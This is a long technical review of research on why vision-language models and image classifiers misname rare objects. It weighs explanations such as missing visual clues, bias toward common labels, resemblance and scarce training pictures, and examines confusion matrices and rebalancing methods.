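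Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each wrong answer along with the reasoning behind it and judged whether the model had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers involved such a mistake. When the researchers replaced the picture in those questions with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of them correctly. So in about 65% of all the errors (76.3% × 84.9%), the model could recall the fact but had failed to recognise the entity.

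This rules out missing facts as the main cause of the errors, but it doesn't show that the models had learned what the subjects look like. A model that had read about a monument but never processed a picture of it would also fail on the photograph and answer correctly once it had the name. A shortage of pictures would therefore explain the result just as well.

### Adding one clue to the model's reasoning

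Min and colleagues' next experiment examines the failure more directly. They had noticed that successful reasoning often included an "entity-recall clue", a distinctive visual detail that helps recall the entity. For example, one painting shows two bearded men in robes. A model that described only the men and the dim room identified them as scholars, but one that also described the keys beside the seated man identified him as Saint Peter, who is traditionally shown with keys.

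The researchers tested whether such clues cause the success by writing them into the models' reasoning. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed clues after seeing the picture, the question and the right answer. The researchers kept a clue only if it was visible in the picture, didn't give the answer away, and allowed GPT-6 Luna to name the entity without seeing the picture.

The researchers used pictures from ViQuAE and PopVQA, and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. For each question, they took one attempt that had ended in a wrong name and found where its reasoning first proposed a wrong name. Just before that point, they inserted either a clue or a general description of the picture, or inserted nothing, and let the model continue eight times. Compared with inserting nothing, the clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points and the description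 raised it by 2.1. When they inserted the text just after the first wrong name, the clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while the description lowered it by 0.7. The clue helped at both positions in all four models.

Because the models received the clue as words, the experiment shows that they can often get from a written detail, such as "two keys beside the seated man", to the right name. They could have learned to do this from text alone. They had failed to get from the picture to the written detail. This is fairly specific support for the view that the system has the information but doesn't reach it from the picture.

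The experiment by Min and colleagues is weaker support for applying that view to rare objects. They chose questions that each model sometimes answered correctly, to make sure it had the necessary knowledge, but this also excluded every entity that the model never recognised. If a chatbot mislabels a night snake in all eight attempts, the experiment doesn't show whether a clue would help.

The comparison with general descriptions is also lenient. The clues came from a model that already had the answer, and they had to be good enough for GPT-6 Luna to name the entity without the picture. Descriptions such as "a man in a robe" didn't have to meet that standard, so it would be surprising if the clues didn't help more. An equally specific detail that doesn't identify the subject, such as the pattern on a curtain, would have been a better control, because it would show whether attention to detail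 helps in itself.

Min and colleagues also used GPT-6 Luna to screen the clues and to judge the ViQuAE errors. Any systematic errors Luna makes could have affected both results.

### Rewarding the model for mentioning a clue

If models miss clues that they could use, training them to look for clues should improve recognition. Min and colleagues tried this with a method called ClueRL, which builds on a common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, here eight. Training then makes the text of better-than-average answers more likely and the text of worse ones less likely. Each answer gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the strength of the adjustment, called the advantage, is

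$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

This treats every word of a wrong answer as bad, even if the reasoning mentioned the keys and then drew the wrong conclusion. ClueRL therefore computes a second advantage, $\hat{A}^c$, from whether the reasoning mentions a clue, and adds it only to the words that state the clue:

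$$\hat{A} + \lambda \, \frac{\bar{L}}{|S|} \, \hat{A}^c$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average length of a response, $|S|$ is the length of the clue and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose half the responses mention a clue, so $\hat{A}^c$ is +1 for those that do, and the average response has 2,000 word pieces and the clue has 20. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the words that state the clue gain 70, which brings their total to +69.4 in a wrong answer. Training then strongly encourages the clue while still discouraging the rest of the answer. Without the multiplier $\bar{L}/|S|$, the smaller of the two models scored 44.4% on a validation set, the same as with ordinary GRPO, compared with 47.9% for the full method.

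These are the average accuracies on three tests of naming the subject of a picture:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for right answers only | Rewarded for clues too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.6% | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.6% | 36.8% | 37.7% |

The full gains were 1.9 and 2.1 points, but more than half of each came from ordinary training on correct answers. The clue reward added only 0.7 and 0.9 points.

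The gains are small, but they help identify the cause of the errors. Min and colleagues left the image encoders unchanged and kept the test entities out of the training data. The models therefore can't have improved by learning those entities or by extracting more from the pictures, and must have made better use of the knowledge and visual information they already had. For example, when shown a satellite picture of the Dead Sea, the original Qwen3.5-9B mistook the rectangular evaporation ponds at the lake's southern end for a channel system and identified the lake as the Sea of Galilee. After training with ClueRL, it recognised the ponds and named the lake correctly.

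Training also made recognition more consistent. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B recognised 693 of 2,264 pictures in all eight attempts. The number rose to 750 with ordinary GRPO and 794 with ClueRL.

But spotting a clue is often not enough. In WorldVQA, one of the three tests, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a clue 59.0% of the time when the picture contained one, but named the entity in those pictures correctly only 25.9% of the time. So in at least 33% of these attempts, it mentioned a clue and still failed. A small model may lack the fact that connects the clue to the name, since the clues only had to work for the much more knowledgeable GPT-6 Luna. Min and colleagues accept that scarce knowledge of rare entities is a separate problem, which their training doesn't address.

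### Objects with more text are also easier

Accuracy tends to rise with the amount of text about an object. If the only problem were getting from pictures to stored text, systems might do as badly on famous objects as on obscure ones, because the problem would affect both. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report in *Salient Knowledge Pathways* that their system answered 14.2% of questions correctly when the pictured entity had fewer than ten mentions in Wikipedia, and 42.7% when it had at least 100. On ViQuAE, accuracy was 41.2% for entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views a month and 74.3% for those whose pages had more than 10,000.

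These figures are weak evidence about recognition, however. They measure whether the system correctly answered a question about the entity, using Wikipedia passages it looks up, and it can recognise the entity but still answer wrongly. In one of Mohammad and Bayazıt's examples, someone asks when a monument was erected. Wikipedia mentions the monument only twice, so the system retrieved passages about better-documented landmarks nearby and answered 1923 instead of 1956. Mohammad and Bayazıt blame the search for this error and say that the visual part worked. In their appendix, they also note unresolved conflicts among some of the paper's figures, such as the amount of computation used in training.

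Even a clean measurement of recognition would not easily separate the effect of text from that of photographs, because people usually take more photographs of the things they write more about. A famous cathedral has a long article and millions of captioned pictures, while an obscure chapel has little of either. It would be more informative to test objects with plenty of text but few pictures, such as a deep-sea fish with a detailed scientific description and three photographs. If systems recognised such fish no better than fish with equally few photographs and hardly any text, the text would be adding little.

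### Which wrong name the system gives

A system's failure to reach the right name doesn't by itself determine which wrong name it gives. In Min and colleagues' published examples, the wrong answer isn't clearly the more common one. A model mistook the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee, and Syracuse University for the University of Northern Iowa, which is probably less famous. It also mistook the painting of Saints Peter and Paul for James Tissot's *The Two Doctors*, which is surely less well known than either saint.

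Three examples prove very little, especially since the researchers chose them to illustrate clues. The full study can't resolve the question either, because GPT-6 Luna recorded only whether a model had settled on a different entity, not whether that entity was better known than the right one. But the models' answers include the wrong names, so researchers could compare how often each wrong name and the right one appear in a large collection of captions, without running the models again.

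## Whether the errors run from rare labels to common ones

The explanations differ on which wrong names a system gives night snakes, and its low accuracy on them doesn't show which names those are. The label-prior view predicts that the system will mistake night snakes for common species more often than their resemblance can explain. The resemblance view predicts only that it will mistake them for lookalikes, common or rare, and the too-few-pictures view doesn't predict which species it will mistake them for.

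Low accuracy on a rare class is therefore weak evidence that a model is biased towards common labels. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes a model that read 549 different handwritten numerical codes. It misread every example of two of the rarest, 324 and 333. But when it misread 324, its most frequent answers were 224, 334, 384 and 534, which look like 324, rather than the most common codes, such as 531 and 899.

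### Reading direction from a confusion matrix

In a confusion matrix, each row is a true class and each column is a label the system gave. Comparing the cell for night snakes labelled "garter snake" with the cell for garter snakes labelled "night snake" shows the direction of the errors between the two snakes.

The cells have to contain rates, because raw counts can point the wrong way. Suppose a test has 100 pictures of night snakes and 10,000 of garter snakes. If the system mislabels 40% of the night snakes as garter snakes and 5% of the garter snakes as night snakes, it makes 40 errors in one direction and 500 in the other. By count, most errors run from the common snake to the rare one, although a night snake is eight times as likely to get the wrong name. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, use the difference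 between the two rates:

$$\Delta(r, c) = f(r \to c) - f(c \to r)$$

Here $f(r \to c)$ is the share of test examples of the rare class $r$ that the system labels as the common class $c$. In the snake example, $\Delta$ is 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35.

Rates can still mislead unless they are compared with chance. Suppose a system has 1,000 labels and picks its wrong answers at random. For an object in the rarest tenth, at least 90% of the other labels are more common, so at least 90% of the errors would replace the right label with a more common one. Similarly, almost any misreading of the handwritten code 324 replaces it with a more common code, because hardly any codes are rarer.

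A fair test compares the label the system assigned with others that fit the picture equally well. Suppose herpetologists judge two species equally similar to the night snake, and one has 40,000 training pictures while the other has 400. If the number of training pictures doesn't matter, the system should mistake night snakes for each species about equally often. If it nearly always labels them as the species with 40,000 pictures, resemblance can't explain the difference.

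*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* used a cruder test, counting how often systems returned each label on a balanced test set. CLIP hardly favoured common labels, but the paper suggests that models that generate text may favour them more. Language models show a similar preference on text-only questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), when "none of the above" was correct, models chose it only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

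### Disappointed faces labelled as sad

Agarwal and colleagues published one of the few chatbot confusion matrices that bear on this question. They asked several models to name the emotion in short video clips of people. The test set had 495 clips from the MAFW collection, 45 for each of its eleven emotion labels.

The training data of these chatbots isn't public, so the researchers estimated how rare each emotion was from how often its name occurs in Google Books. The correlation between these word frequencies in English books and the models' scores on each emotion was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. For Chinese books it was 0.63 for Gemini and 0.75 for Qwen.

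These scores are F1 scores, which differ from per-class accuracy. F1 combines recall $R$, which is another name for per-class accuracy, with precision $P$, the share of a label's uses that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Qwen2.5-VL recognised 64% of the neutral faces, but only 15% of the faces it labelled neutral were neutral, so its F1 for "neutral" was 0.25. Because a low F1 can mean either that a model misses an emotion or that it applies the label too often, the correlations can't show whether models mislabel rare emotions as common ones.

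The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on only eleven emotions. With that few data points, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.95. The Chinese results add little independent support, since word frequencies in the two languages are correlated at 0.88.

Word frequency is also a doubtful proxy for the number of training pictures. Books use "neutral" to describe countries, gears and electrical wires, and someone who posts a photo of a disappointed child may well not use the word "disappointment" in the caption. Agarwal and colleagues themselves call word frequency a non-causal proxy.

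Two specialised classifiers, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, provide better evidence about frequency because they were trained on MAFW itself, where the number of clips per emotion is known. MAE-DFER had an F1 of 0.70 for happiness, a common class, but 0.22 for disappointment and 0.18 for contempt, which are rare.

Qwen2.5-VL's confusion matrix is the important evidence on the direction of errors. The model labelled 12 of the 45 disappointed faces "sadness", but only 2 of the 45 sad faces "disappointment". If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The imbalance was even greater for "neutral". The model gave that label to 26 disappointed faces, 26 contemptuous ones and 25 helpless ones, but called only one neutral face disappointed, one contemptuous and none helpless.

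Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on common labels, and a simple comparison with chance supports this. They describe five emotions in MAFW as frequent (anger, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise) and three as rare (contempt, disappointment and helplessness). In the matrix, 110 of the model's 130 errors on the rare three, or 85%, went to the frequent five. If the model had picked wrong labels at random, half of the errors would have gone there, because five of the ten wrong labels are frequent.

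But 102 of those 110 errors went to just two labels, neutral and sadness. Of the 28 errors outside those two labels, only 8 (29%) went to anger, happiness or surprise, slightly less than the 38% expected by chance. The model was strongly biased toward two common labels, with no visible bias toward the other three.

The model also mislabeled common emotions as "neutral". It labeled 18 of the 45 happy faces neutral and only one neutral face happy. That gives a $\Delta$ of 0.38, the same as for anxiety, which Agarwal and colleagues count as rare. For surprise, $\Delta$ is 0.29, the same as for disgust. Their published comparison omits these pairs. Its controls are pairs of common emotions that resemble each other, such as anger and disgust, where $\Delta$ is only 0.02, and none of them includes "neutral". The comparison also treats disgust as rare in one half and as common in the other.

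"Neutral" is also the natural answer when a model detects no expression. Agarwal and colleagues' other main finding makes this a serious alternative explanation. Chatbots usually process only a few frames of a video, and some telling expressions last only a quarter to half a second. At one frame per second, such an expression would fall between frames 50 to 75% of the time, and the face might well look neutral in the frames the model sees. When the researchers added written descriptions of the movements between frames, Qwen2.5-VL's average F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.273. Contempt and disappointment may also be subtler than happiness, in which case a model would miss them more often even if it had trained on equal numbers of each.

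The one-sided confusion between disappointment and sadness is easier to explain as a label prior, a general preference for the label "sadness". Over the whole test, the model wrongly used "sadness" 50 times and "disappointment" 10 times, a ratio of five to one. When it confused these two emotions with each other, the ratio was six to one, which is only slightly more lopsided. A label prior would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the prior came from how often the words or faces occurred in training.

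### Balanced training moved the errors to a rare label

To test whether imbalance was the cause, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL further on about 1,500 MAFW clips, with the same number for each emotion. The table shows how often the model then used each label on the test set. A perfect model would use each label 45 times. The figures for balanced training are calculated from the published precision and recall.

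| Label | Uses before | Correct before | Uses after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 190 | 29 | 59 | 15 |
| Sadness | 78 | 28 | 50 | 23 |
| Disgust | 57 | 10 | 35 | 11 |
| Fear | 43 | 18 | 34 | 17 |
| Anger | 34 | 14 | 61 | 19 |
| Happiness | 33 | 21 | 50 | 28 |
| Surprise | 19 | 7 | 40 | 14 |
| Anxiety | 14 | 3 | 28 | 7 |
| Contempt | 13 | 3 | 17 | 6 |
| Disappointment | 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
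| Helplessness | 2 | 0 | 117 | 23 |

The preference for "neutral" mostly disappeared, and average F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.315. This supports the idea that the earlier errors came from bias rather than an inability to tell the emotions apart. The clearest case is helplessness, where the model went from recognising none of the 45 faces to recognising 23.

However, "helplessness" then became the most overused label, with 94 wrong uses. It is one of the rarest emotions in MAFW and one of the rarer words in books, and the new training data contained no more of it than of anything else, so frequency can't explain why the model overused it. The model also did slightly worse than before on disappointment, the paper's main example of a rare emotion mislabelled as a common one.

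The researchers also didn't train a second copy of Qwen2.5-VL on 1,500 clips in MAFW's natural proportions for comparison. Without that control, they can't isolate the effect of balance, because any further training on MAFW, balanced or not, would teach the model what the dataset's annotators meant by "neutral". The specialised classifiers come closer to such a test, because the researchers trained them on both the natural and the balanced mix. These classifiers also used labels more evenly after training on balanced data, although the balanced set was only a sixth of the size.

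### Horses labelled as cows and deer

Some training data for recognizing animals is public, so researchers can count how often each label appears instead of estimating it from books. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025) describes classifiers trained on camera-trap pictures from five sites in the United States. The full dataset has 3.7 million pictures in 48 classes of animal. More than half show domestic cows, so the researchers kept at most 100,000 pictures per class. This left about 816,000, still very unevenly divided among the classes.

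Liu and Burghardt's best classifier was right on 99.4% of the test pictures from the same collection. That figure overstates its accuracy, because a camera trap takes several pictures in quick succession, and near-copies of a test picture can end up in the training data. Accuracy fell to 52.6% when they tested the classifier on nine of the same animals in a separate collection, ENA, after removing any overlap in place or time.

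The classifier labelled none of the 63 horses correctly. It labelled 28 as "domestic cow", 19 as "red deer", and the other 16 as coyotes, cougars, black bears, other deer and, in one case, an unidentified bird. If it had chosen at random among the 47 wrong labels, it would have labelled fewer than three horses as cows or red deer, instead of 47 horses.

Both of those labels are among the five most common classes in the training data. Horses are common and often photographed, but this collection contains few pictures of them. The error therefore seems to depend on how common the animal is in the training data rather than how common or well documented it is in general. This is good evidence that such errors also affect familiar objects.

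This result is weaker evidence that frequency determines which wrong label the classifier gives. Cows and red deer are also large, four-legged grazing animals, so they would be sensible guesses for a horse even if they were rare. The classifier labeled no horse as a wild boar, although wild boar is also one of the most common classes, so resemblance clearly narrowed the choice. The results don't include a rare animal that looks as much like a horse as a cow does.

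The pictures were also difficult. Many of the ENA horses appear at night, in odd poses or only in part, while the training pictures of horses are often blurred or obstructed. Liu and Burghardt report that the classifier almost always chose cow or red deer when the whole body wasn't visible. They blame both a bias towards common classes and "unseen" views. Both could contribute to the same error, as with the polar bear on grass, because a horse's flank in the dark has few features that would rule out a cow.

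Partial views probably don't fully explain the errors, because the classifier failed on all 63 horses, including any in full view. The researchers don't report how many were in full view. Separate counts of horses shown whole and in part would help show how much of the error comes from the view.

The other animals in the study complicate both readings. All nine classes in the ENA test are relatively rare in the training data, yet the classifier recognised 88% of the coyotes and 77% of the black bears. It recognised none of the 427 wild turkeys, but it labelled 193 of them "unidentified bird", which is correct but not specific, and another 113 "wild boar". A turkey doesn't look much like a boar, so this is perhaps better evidence of a bias towards common labels than the horses are. However, a partly hidden turkey at night may look like little more than a dark shape.

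*Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026), the extended version of the study, reports the same failure in a common class. On camera-trap pictures from Missouri, the classifier recognised only 0.05% of the wild boars and most often called them red deer. The researchers suspect that their method of helping rare classes had made the common ones more fragile. Still, the classifier had plenty of training pictures of wild boars, and it failed on them in a new place as badly as it failed on horses.

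### One-way errors between equally common classes

Resemblance alone can make errors run one way, even between equally common classes. Agarwal and colleagues argue instead that if two emotions merely resembled each other, a model would confuse them equally in both directions. Take the blotched snake with its head under a leaf again, but this time with 1,000 training pictures of each species. Half of the night snakes and 1% of the garter snakes look like this, so the best label for every such picture is "night snake", which is right for 500 of the 510. The system will then mislabel ten garter snakes as night snakes and no night snakes as garter snakes.

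Human judgements of similarity are asymmetric too. As Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) note in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, people judge a robin to be more like a bird than a bird is like a robin. So someone who calls a robin a "bird" more often than they call a bird a "robin" need not be biased towards common words.

In unfamiliar conditions, a classifier can wrongly assign objects to a class with a varied appearance. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of horse and cow pictures, but all the horses stand in profile in daylight, while the cows appear at all hours and from every side. A horse photographed from behind at night may resemble some of the cow pictures more than any of the horse pictures. This fits Cui and colleagues' results on balanced data, where the labels that networks overused belonged to hard classes with varied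 pictures.

Caglar and colleagues measured which wrong labels were chosen on a balanced test with 16 kinds of object, using photographs distorted by noise, filters and other means. They compared neural networks' answers with about 83,000 answers from people. The networks' errors were much more concentrated. On average, the three labels most often chosen in error accounted for 63% of the networks' errors, compared with 41% of people's.

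Those labels changed with the distortion. For one network, ResNet-152, they were mainly bottle, chair and clock under a filter that removed coarse shapes, and dog and keyboard under random noise. If they had attracted errors only because they were common in training, they should have stayed the same. ImageNet's many dog breeds may have given "dog" a frequency advantage, but "keyboard" presumably had none. A fixed prior may still have influenced the answers, since each distortion changes which labels fit the picture, but the prior alone can't explain the change.

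Uneven use of labels is also not enough by itself to show a frequency bias. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that CLIP returned some ImageNet labels far more often than others. Most of the ten labels it returned least often were for classes it strongly confused with others, and the paper attributes the imbalance largely to similarity between classes.

Reversing the frequencies would distinguish between these explanations better than any confusion matrix from a single model. Researchers could train one network on 100,000 pictures of cows and 1,000 of horses, and another on 1,000 cows and 100,000 horses, using pictures from the same camera sites and with a similar range of views. If frequency determines the direction of the errors, the second network should label cows as horses. If it still labels horses as cows, the cause must be something about how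 the two animals look.

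## Whether correcting the imbalance corrects the errors

Each explanation implies a different remedy. CLIP needs more photographs of night snakes if it misnames them because it has learned from too few. But if the error comes from a bias toward common labels, removing that bias should fix it without new photographs.

| Explanation | Remedy that should work | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
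| Too few pictures | More pictures of the rare object | Accuracy rises as much without new pictures |
| A learned preference for common labels | A corrected preference among labels | The errors stay, or move to other labels |
| Resemblance and unusual views | More varied views | Near-identical pictures help as much as varied ones |
| No route from picture to name | A better name, a clue or a search | The system still fails when it can look things up |

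In practice the remedies overlap. Adding 500 photographs of night snakes would also even out the classes, show the snake from more angles and attach its name to more pictures, so an improvement could fit all four rows.

For classifiers with a fixed list of labels, retraining the last layer or adjusting the logits greatly raised accuracy on rare classes without new images. Pretrained models are harder to correct because outsiders often don't know the mix of classes in their training data, and a correction based on the wrong mix can make the model worse.

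### Reusing pictures from the original training data

Parashar and colleagues followed their renaming method with a second one, REAL-Linear, which uses pictures. For each class, they searched LAION's captions for any of the class's names and ranked the matches by how close each caption was to those names. They kept the top 500 pictures per class, or fewer where LAION didn't have that many. They left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier, the equivalent of a network's last layer, to sort the encoded pictures into classes, with the encoded names as extra examples. Finally, they combined its weights $W$ with the weights $W_{zs}$ that CLIP derives from the names alone:

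$$\bar{W} = W + W_{zs}$$

Each label's score is based half on pictures and half on text. Training the classifier for ImageNet took two minutes on one graphics card.

The pictures came from LAION-400M, and the CLIP model had already trained on that whole collection. REAL-Linear therefore adds no pictures that were missing from the original training. These are the accuracies before and after, with "rare" again meaning the fifth of each test set's classes with the fewest captions:

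| Test set | Common, before | Common, after | Rare, before | Rare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 67.8% | 55.2% | 58.9% |
| Birds | 69.1% | 79.3% | 40.1% | 50.4% |
| Flowers | 70.0% | 82.4% | 50.6% | 57.2% |
| Aircraft | 18.9% | 34.4% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Satellite pictures | 65.0% | 69.9% | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Average of nine sets | 65.7% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 56.0% |

Accuracy on rare classes rose by 3.5 points on average, but accuracy on common classes rose by 6.8, so the gap widened. The satellite pictures explain part of the widening, because LAION contains at most one usable picture of some kinds of farmland. Without the satellite pictures, the gains are about 4.5 points for rare classes and 7.0 for common ones.

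Better names had raised accuracy on rare birds by only half a point, but REAL-Linear raised it by ten points with the same image encoder and no new photographs. The encoder must already have extracted features that distinguish many of these species, but CLIP's text-based weights did not use them. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the too-few-pictures explanation, in which the model never learned what a rare bird looks like.

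But the gap between common and rare birds was 29 points both before and after the correction. If only the text-based weights had been at fault, a classifier with up to 500 pictures of each species should have narrowed the gap. Either the encoder extracts less from pictures of rare birds, or rare birds have closer lookalikes, or the search found far fewer than 500 pictures of some of them.

The results for rare aircraft suggest that a scarcity of pictures limited the gain in accuracy. When Parashar and colleagues repeated the experiment with LAION-2B, accuracy on rare aircraft rose by 14.0 points instead of 1.6. They also used a different CLIP model, but the larger collection probably had enough pictures of the rare types for the search to find.

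The number of pictures mattered less elsewhere, where going from 100 per class to 500 added only 0.9 points of accuracy on average. The choice of search terms could matter far more. On car models, accuracy was 71.1% when the researchers searched for the official name alone and 84.4% when they searched for all its synonyms.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of balancing the training data. That would take a second classifier trained on the same number of pictures in LAION's natural proportions. Some of the gain could come from giving CLIP any labelled pictures, balanced or not, which would explain why the common classes benefited so much.

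### Collecting pictures of rare species

Targeted collection does add new pictures, and EntityNet is one example of how much that can help with wildlife. Jianyang Gu and colleagues released a larger example, BioCLIP 2, in 2025. It was trained on about 214 million pictures of living things, compared with about 10 million for the original BioCLIP. Accuracy on BioCLIP's test of rare species rose from about 37% to about 77%.

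The doubling of accuracy is consistent with the view that models mislabel rare objects because they were trained on too few pictures of them, but two other changes contributed. BioCLIP 2 is a larger network, and its training data probably includes photographs of many of the test species, which were deliberately removed from the first BioCLIP's training data. The model also chooses among 400 species in the test, all of them rare. It can't mistake a rare snake for a garter snake if "garter snake" isn't an option, so the score shows that the model can tell rare species apart but gives little indication of how often it would mislabel one as a common species.

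### Showing the unusual pictures more often

If unusual views cause the errors, balancing the pictures within each class should reduce them even when all classes are the same size. Ma, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*. A class of dogs may contain hundreds of brown dogs and only a few white ones, and their method uses the white ones more often in training.

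They listed 20 kinds of attribute, such as colour, material and shape, with more than 300 possible values, and used CLIP to assign every picture one value of each kind. Within each class, they ranked the values from the most frequent to the least. A picture's scarcity score $r$ is the sum of its 20 ranks, and training draws picture $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{1.2}}{\sum_k r_k^{1.2}}$$

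The method is 2.3 times as likely to pick a picture as one with half its score. When it is used with augmentation techniques such as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, more of the patches come from unusual pictures.

On the balanced CIFAR-100 collection, this raised overall accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the network and the technique. On ImageNet, CutMix raised the accuracy of a network called ResNeXt-50 from 49.8% to 51.0%. The gain was 3.5 points on the 40% of test pictures with the rarest combinations of attributes and 1.0 point on the 30% with the most common ones. Since the classes were about the same size, rare combinations seem to make pictures harder to recognize on their own.

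The size of the benefit is uncertain, because some of the published figures conflict. With one technique on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by at least 2.6 points in each of three groups that together make up the whole test set, yet overall accuracy reportedly rose by only 1.6 points, when it should also have risen by at least 2.6. The ImageNet networks were also weak compared with Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50, a similar design that scored 77.8% on the same classes, so their gains may disappear in better-trained networks.

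Sampling a picture more often also can't add a view that the collection lacks. These modest gains are therefore a lower limit on what varied views could achieve, and real photographs from new places might achieve much more.

### When the correction assumes the wrong mix

Correcting a model's preference for some labels over others requires an estimate of how common each class is. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when that estimate is wrong.

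They studied methods that adapt CLIP to a new task using pictures without labels. CLIP labels the pictures itself, and the method then trains it on its own answers. To stop a few favourite labels from taking over, many such methods assume that all classes are equally common. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show 100 garter snakes and two night snakes. A method that insisted on equal numbers would have to label 49 of the garter snakes "night snake". Training on each of those pictures then shifts its representation $v$ away from the encoded name $t$ of the right snake and towards that of the wrong one:

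$$\Delta v \propto t_{\text{night}} - t_{\text{garter}}$$

Chen and colleagues tested this on RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite pictures of 45 kinds of scene. They removed unlabelled pictures until the most common class had 50 times as many as the rarest, then adapted CLIP with CPL, a 2024 method. On a balanced test set, accuracy on the head classes fell from 69.2% to 38.7%, and CLIP gave tail-class labels to 1,060 head-class pictures, up from 428.

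The published percentages fit six head classes with 560 test pictures each, which makes it possible to work out where all 3,360 pictures went:

| Label given to a head-class picture | CLIP unadapted | After CPL | After the new correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 2,325 | 1,300 | 2,449 |
| Another head class | 429 | 164 | 210 |
| A class of middling frequency | 178 | 836 | 309 |
| A tail class | 428 | 1,060 | 392 |

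CPL reversed the usual error, making CLIP mislabel common scenes as rarer ones. Wrong labels from the medium-frequency classes increased about as much as those from the rarest. Accuracy on the tail classes rose by only a little, less than 4 points. Overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 56.7% because the middle group improved, so the correction would look like a success to anyone who checked only that figure.

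"Head" classes here are those for which the researchers kept more adaptation pictures, regardless of how common they were in CLIP's original training data. Satellite pictures are scarce on the web, so some of these classes may well have been tail classes when CLIP first learned them. The experiment therefore shows that assuming all classes are equally common reduces accuracy on common objects when the classes are unequal, much as one region's species frequencies would mislead a herpetologist in another. It doesn't show that removing CLIP's original preferences would reduce that accuracy.

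The same method helps when classes are equally common, as it assumes. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, CPL reached 92.4% accuracy with balanced classes, compared with 90.3% for unadapted CLIP. With a 50-to-1 imbalance, CPL's accuracy fell to 77.7%.

The last column of the table shows results for the first stage of Chen and colleagues' own method, MARS, which doesn't need the class sizes. It keeps the original CLIP as a reference and averages the representations of the pictures that CLIP puts in each class. When training raises the probability of a new label for a picture, the method checks whether the picture is closer to that label's average than to the average for its original label. If it isn't, the method reverses some or all of the increase. This improved accuracy slightly on the head classes and raised it from 56.8% to 65.4% on the tail classes. Checking each change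 against the picture worked better here than only enforcing equal numbers. The balanced training that led Qwen2.5-VL to overuse "helplessness" did not include this kind of check.

### Rare classes that training suppressed

A second study shows that models that could already recognise the rare objects can still develop the preference for common labels. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) further trained six chatbot-style models on 20 classes at a time, ten with many pictures and ten with few. Most of the classes came in lookalike pairs, one common and one rare. For birds, each common species had 29 pictures and each rare species had one.

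Accuracy on the common classes soon approached 100%, while accuracy on the rare ones fell below its level before the extra training. The extra pictures of the common lookalikes caused the drop, as they had in Fang and colleagues' experiments with small networks. A shortage of rare pictures can't explain it, because the models had done better before seeing any of the new pictures. Accuracy on the rare classes fell further when the imbalance was greater and when the rare and common classes looked more alike. On birds and aircraft, it had collapsed by the time common pictures outnumbered rare ones by about 30 to 1, while on food most of it remained even at ratios above 100 to 1.

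To find out whether the models had lost the information or merely stopped using it, Ben Baruch and colleagues split the computation in two. Each layer of such a model adds an update to a running list of numbers, $h$. For each layer $\ell$, they separated the update that the original model would have made, $u_\ell$, from the change that the extra training introduced, $c_\ell$. They then multiplied the change by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that the next layer receives

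$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell + \lambda\, c_\ell$$

The trained model works as usual when $\lambda = 1$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the change from these layers. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raised accuracy on rare foods from 67.9% to 89.2% and on rare aircraft from 34.3% to 77.7%. The unbalanced training had suppressed the model's ability to recognise these rare objects but had not erased it.

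Changing the prompt between training and testing recovered some of the accuracy on rare classes. The researchers wrote six prompts that described the classes in different ways, plus a plain one that only listed the names. When they trained a model with one description and tested it with another, accuracy rose on average from 40.8% to 46.3% on rare birds and from 65.7% to 71.7% on rare foods. Accuracy fell 6.6 points on common birds and barely changed on common foods. Swapping one plain list of names for another didn't help, so new wording alone doesn't explain the gain. The mismatched description seems to trigger less of what the model learned in the unbalanced training.

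Ordinary rebalancing, which shows the rare pictures as often as the common ones without adding any, also helped. It raised accuracy on rare birds from 40.8% to 57.4%, even though the model saw the same single photograph of each species repeatedly. Combining it with the best of the other prompts gave 71.0%, but the researchers identified that prompt from the test results, which inflates the figure.

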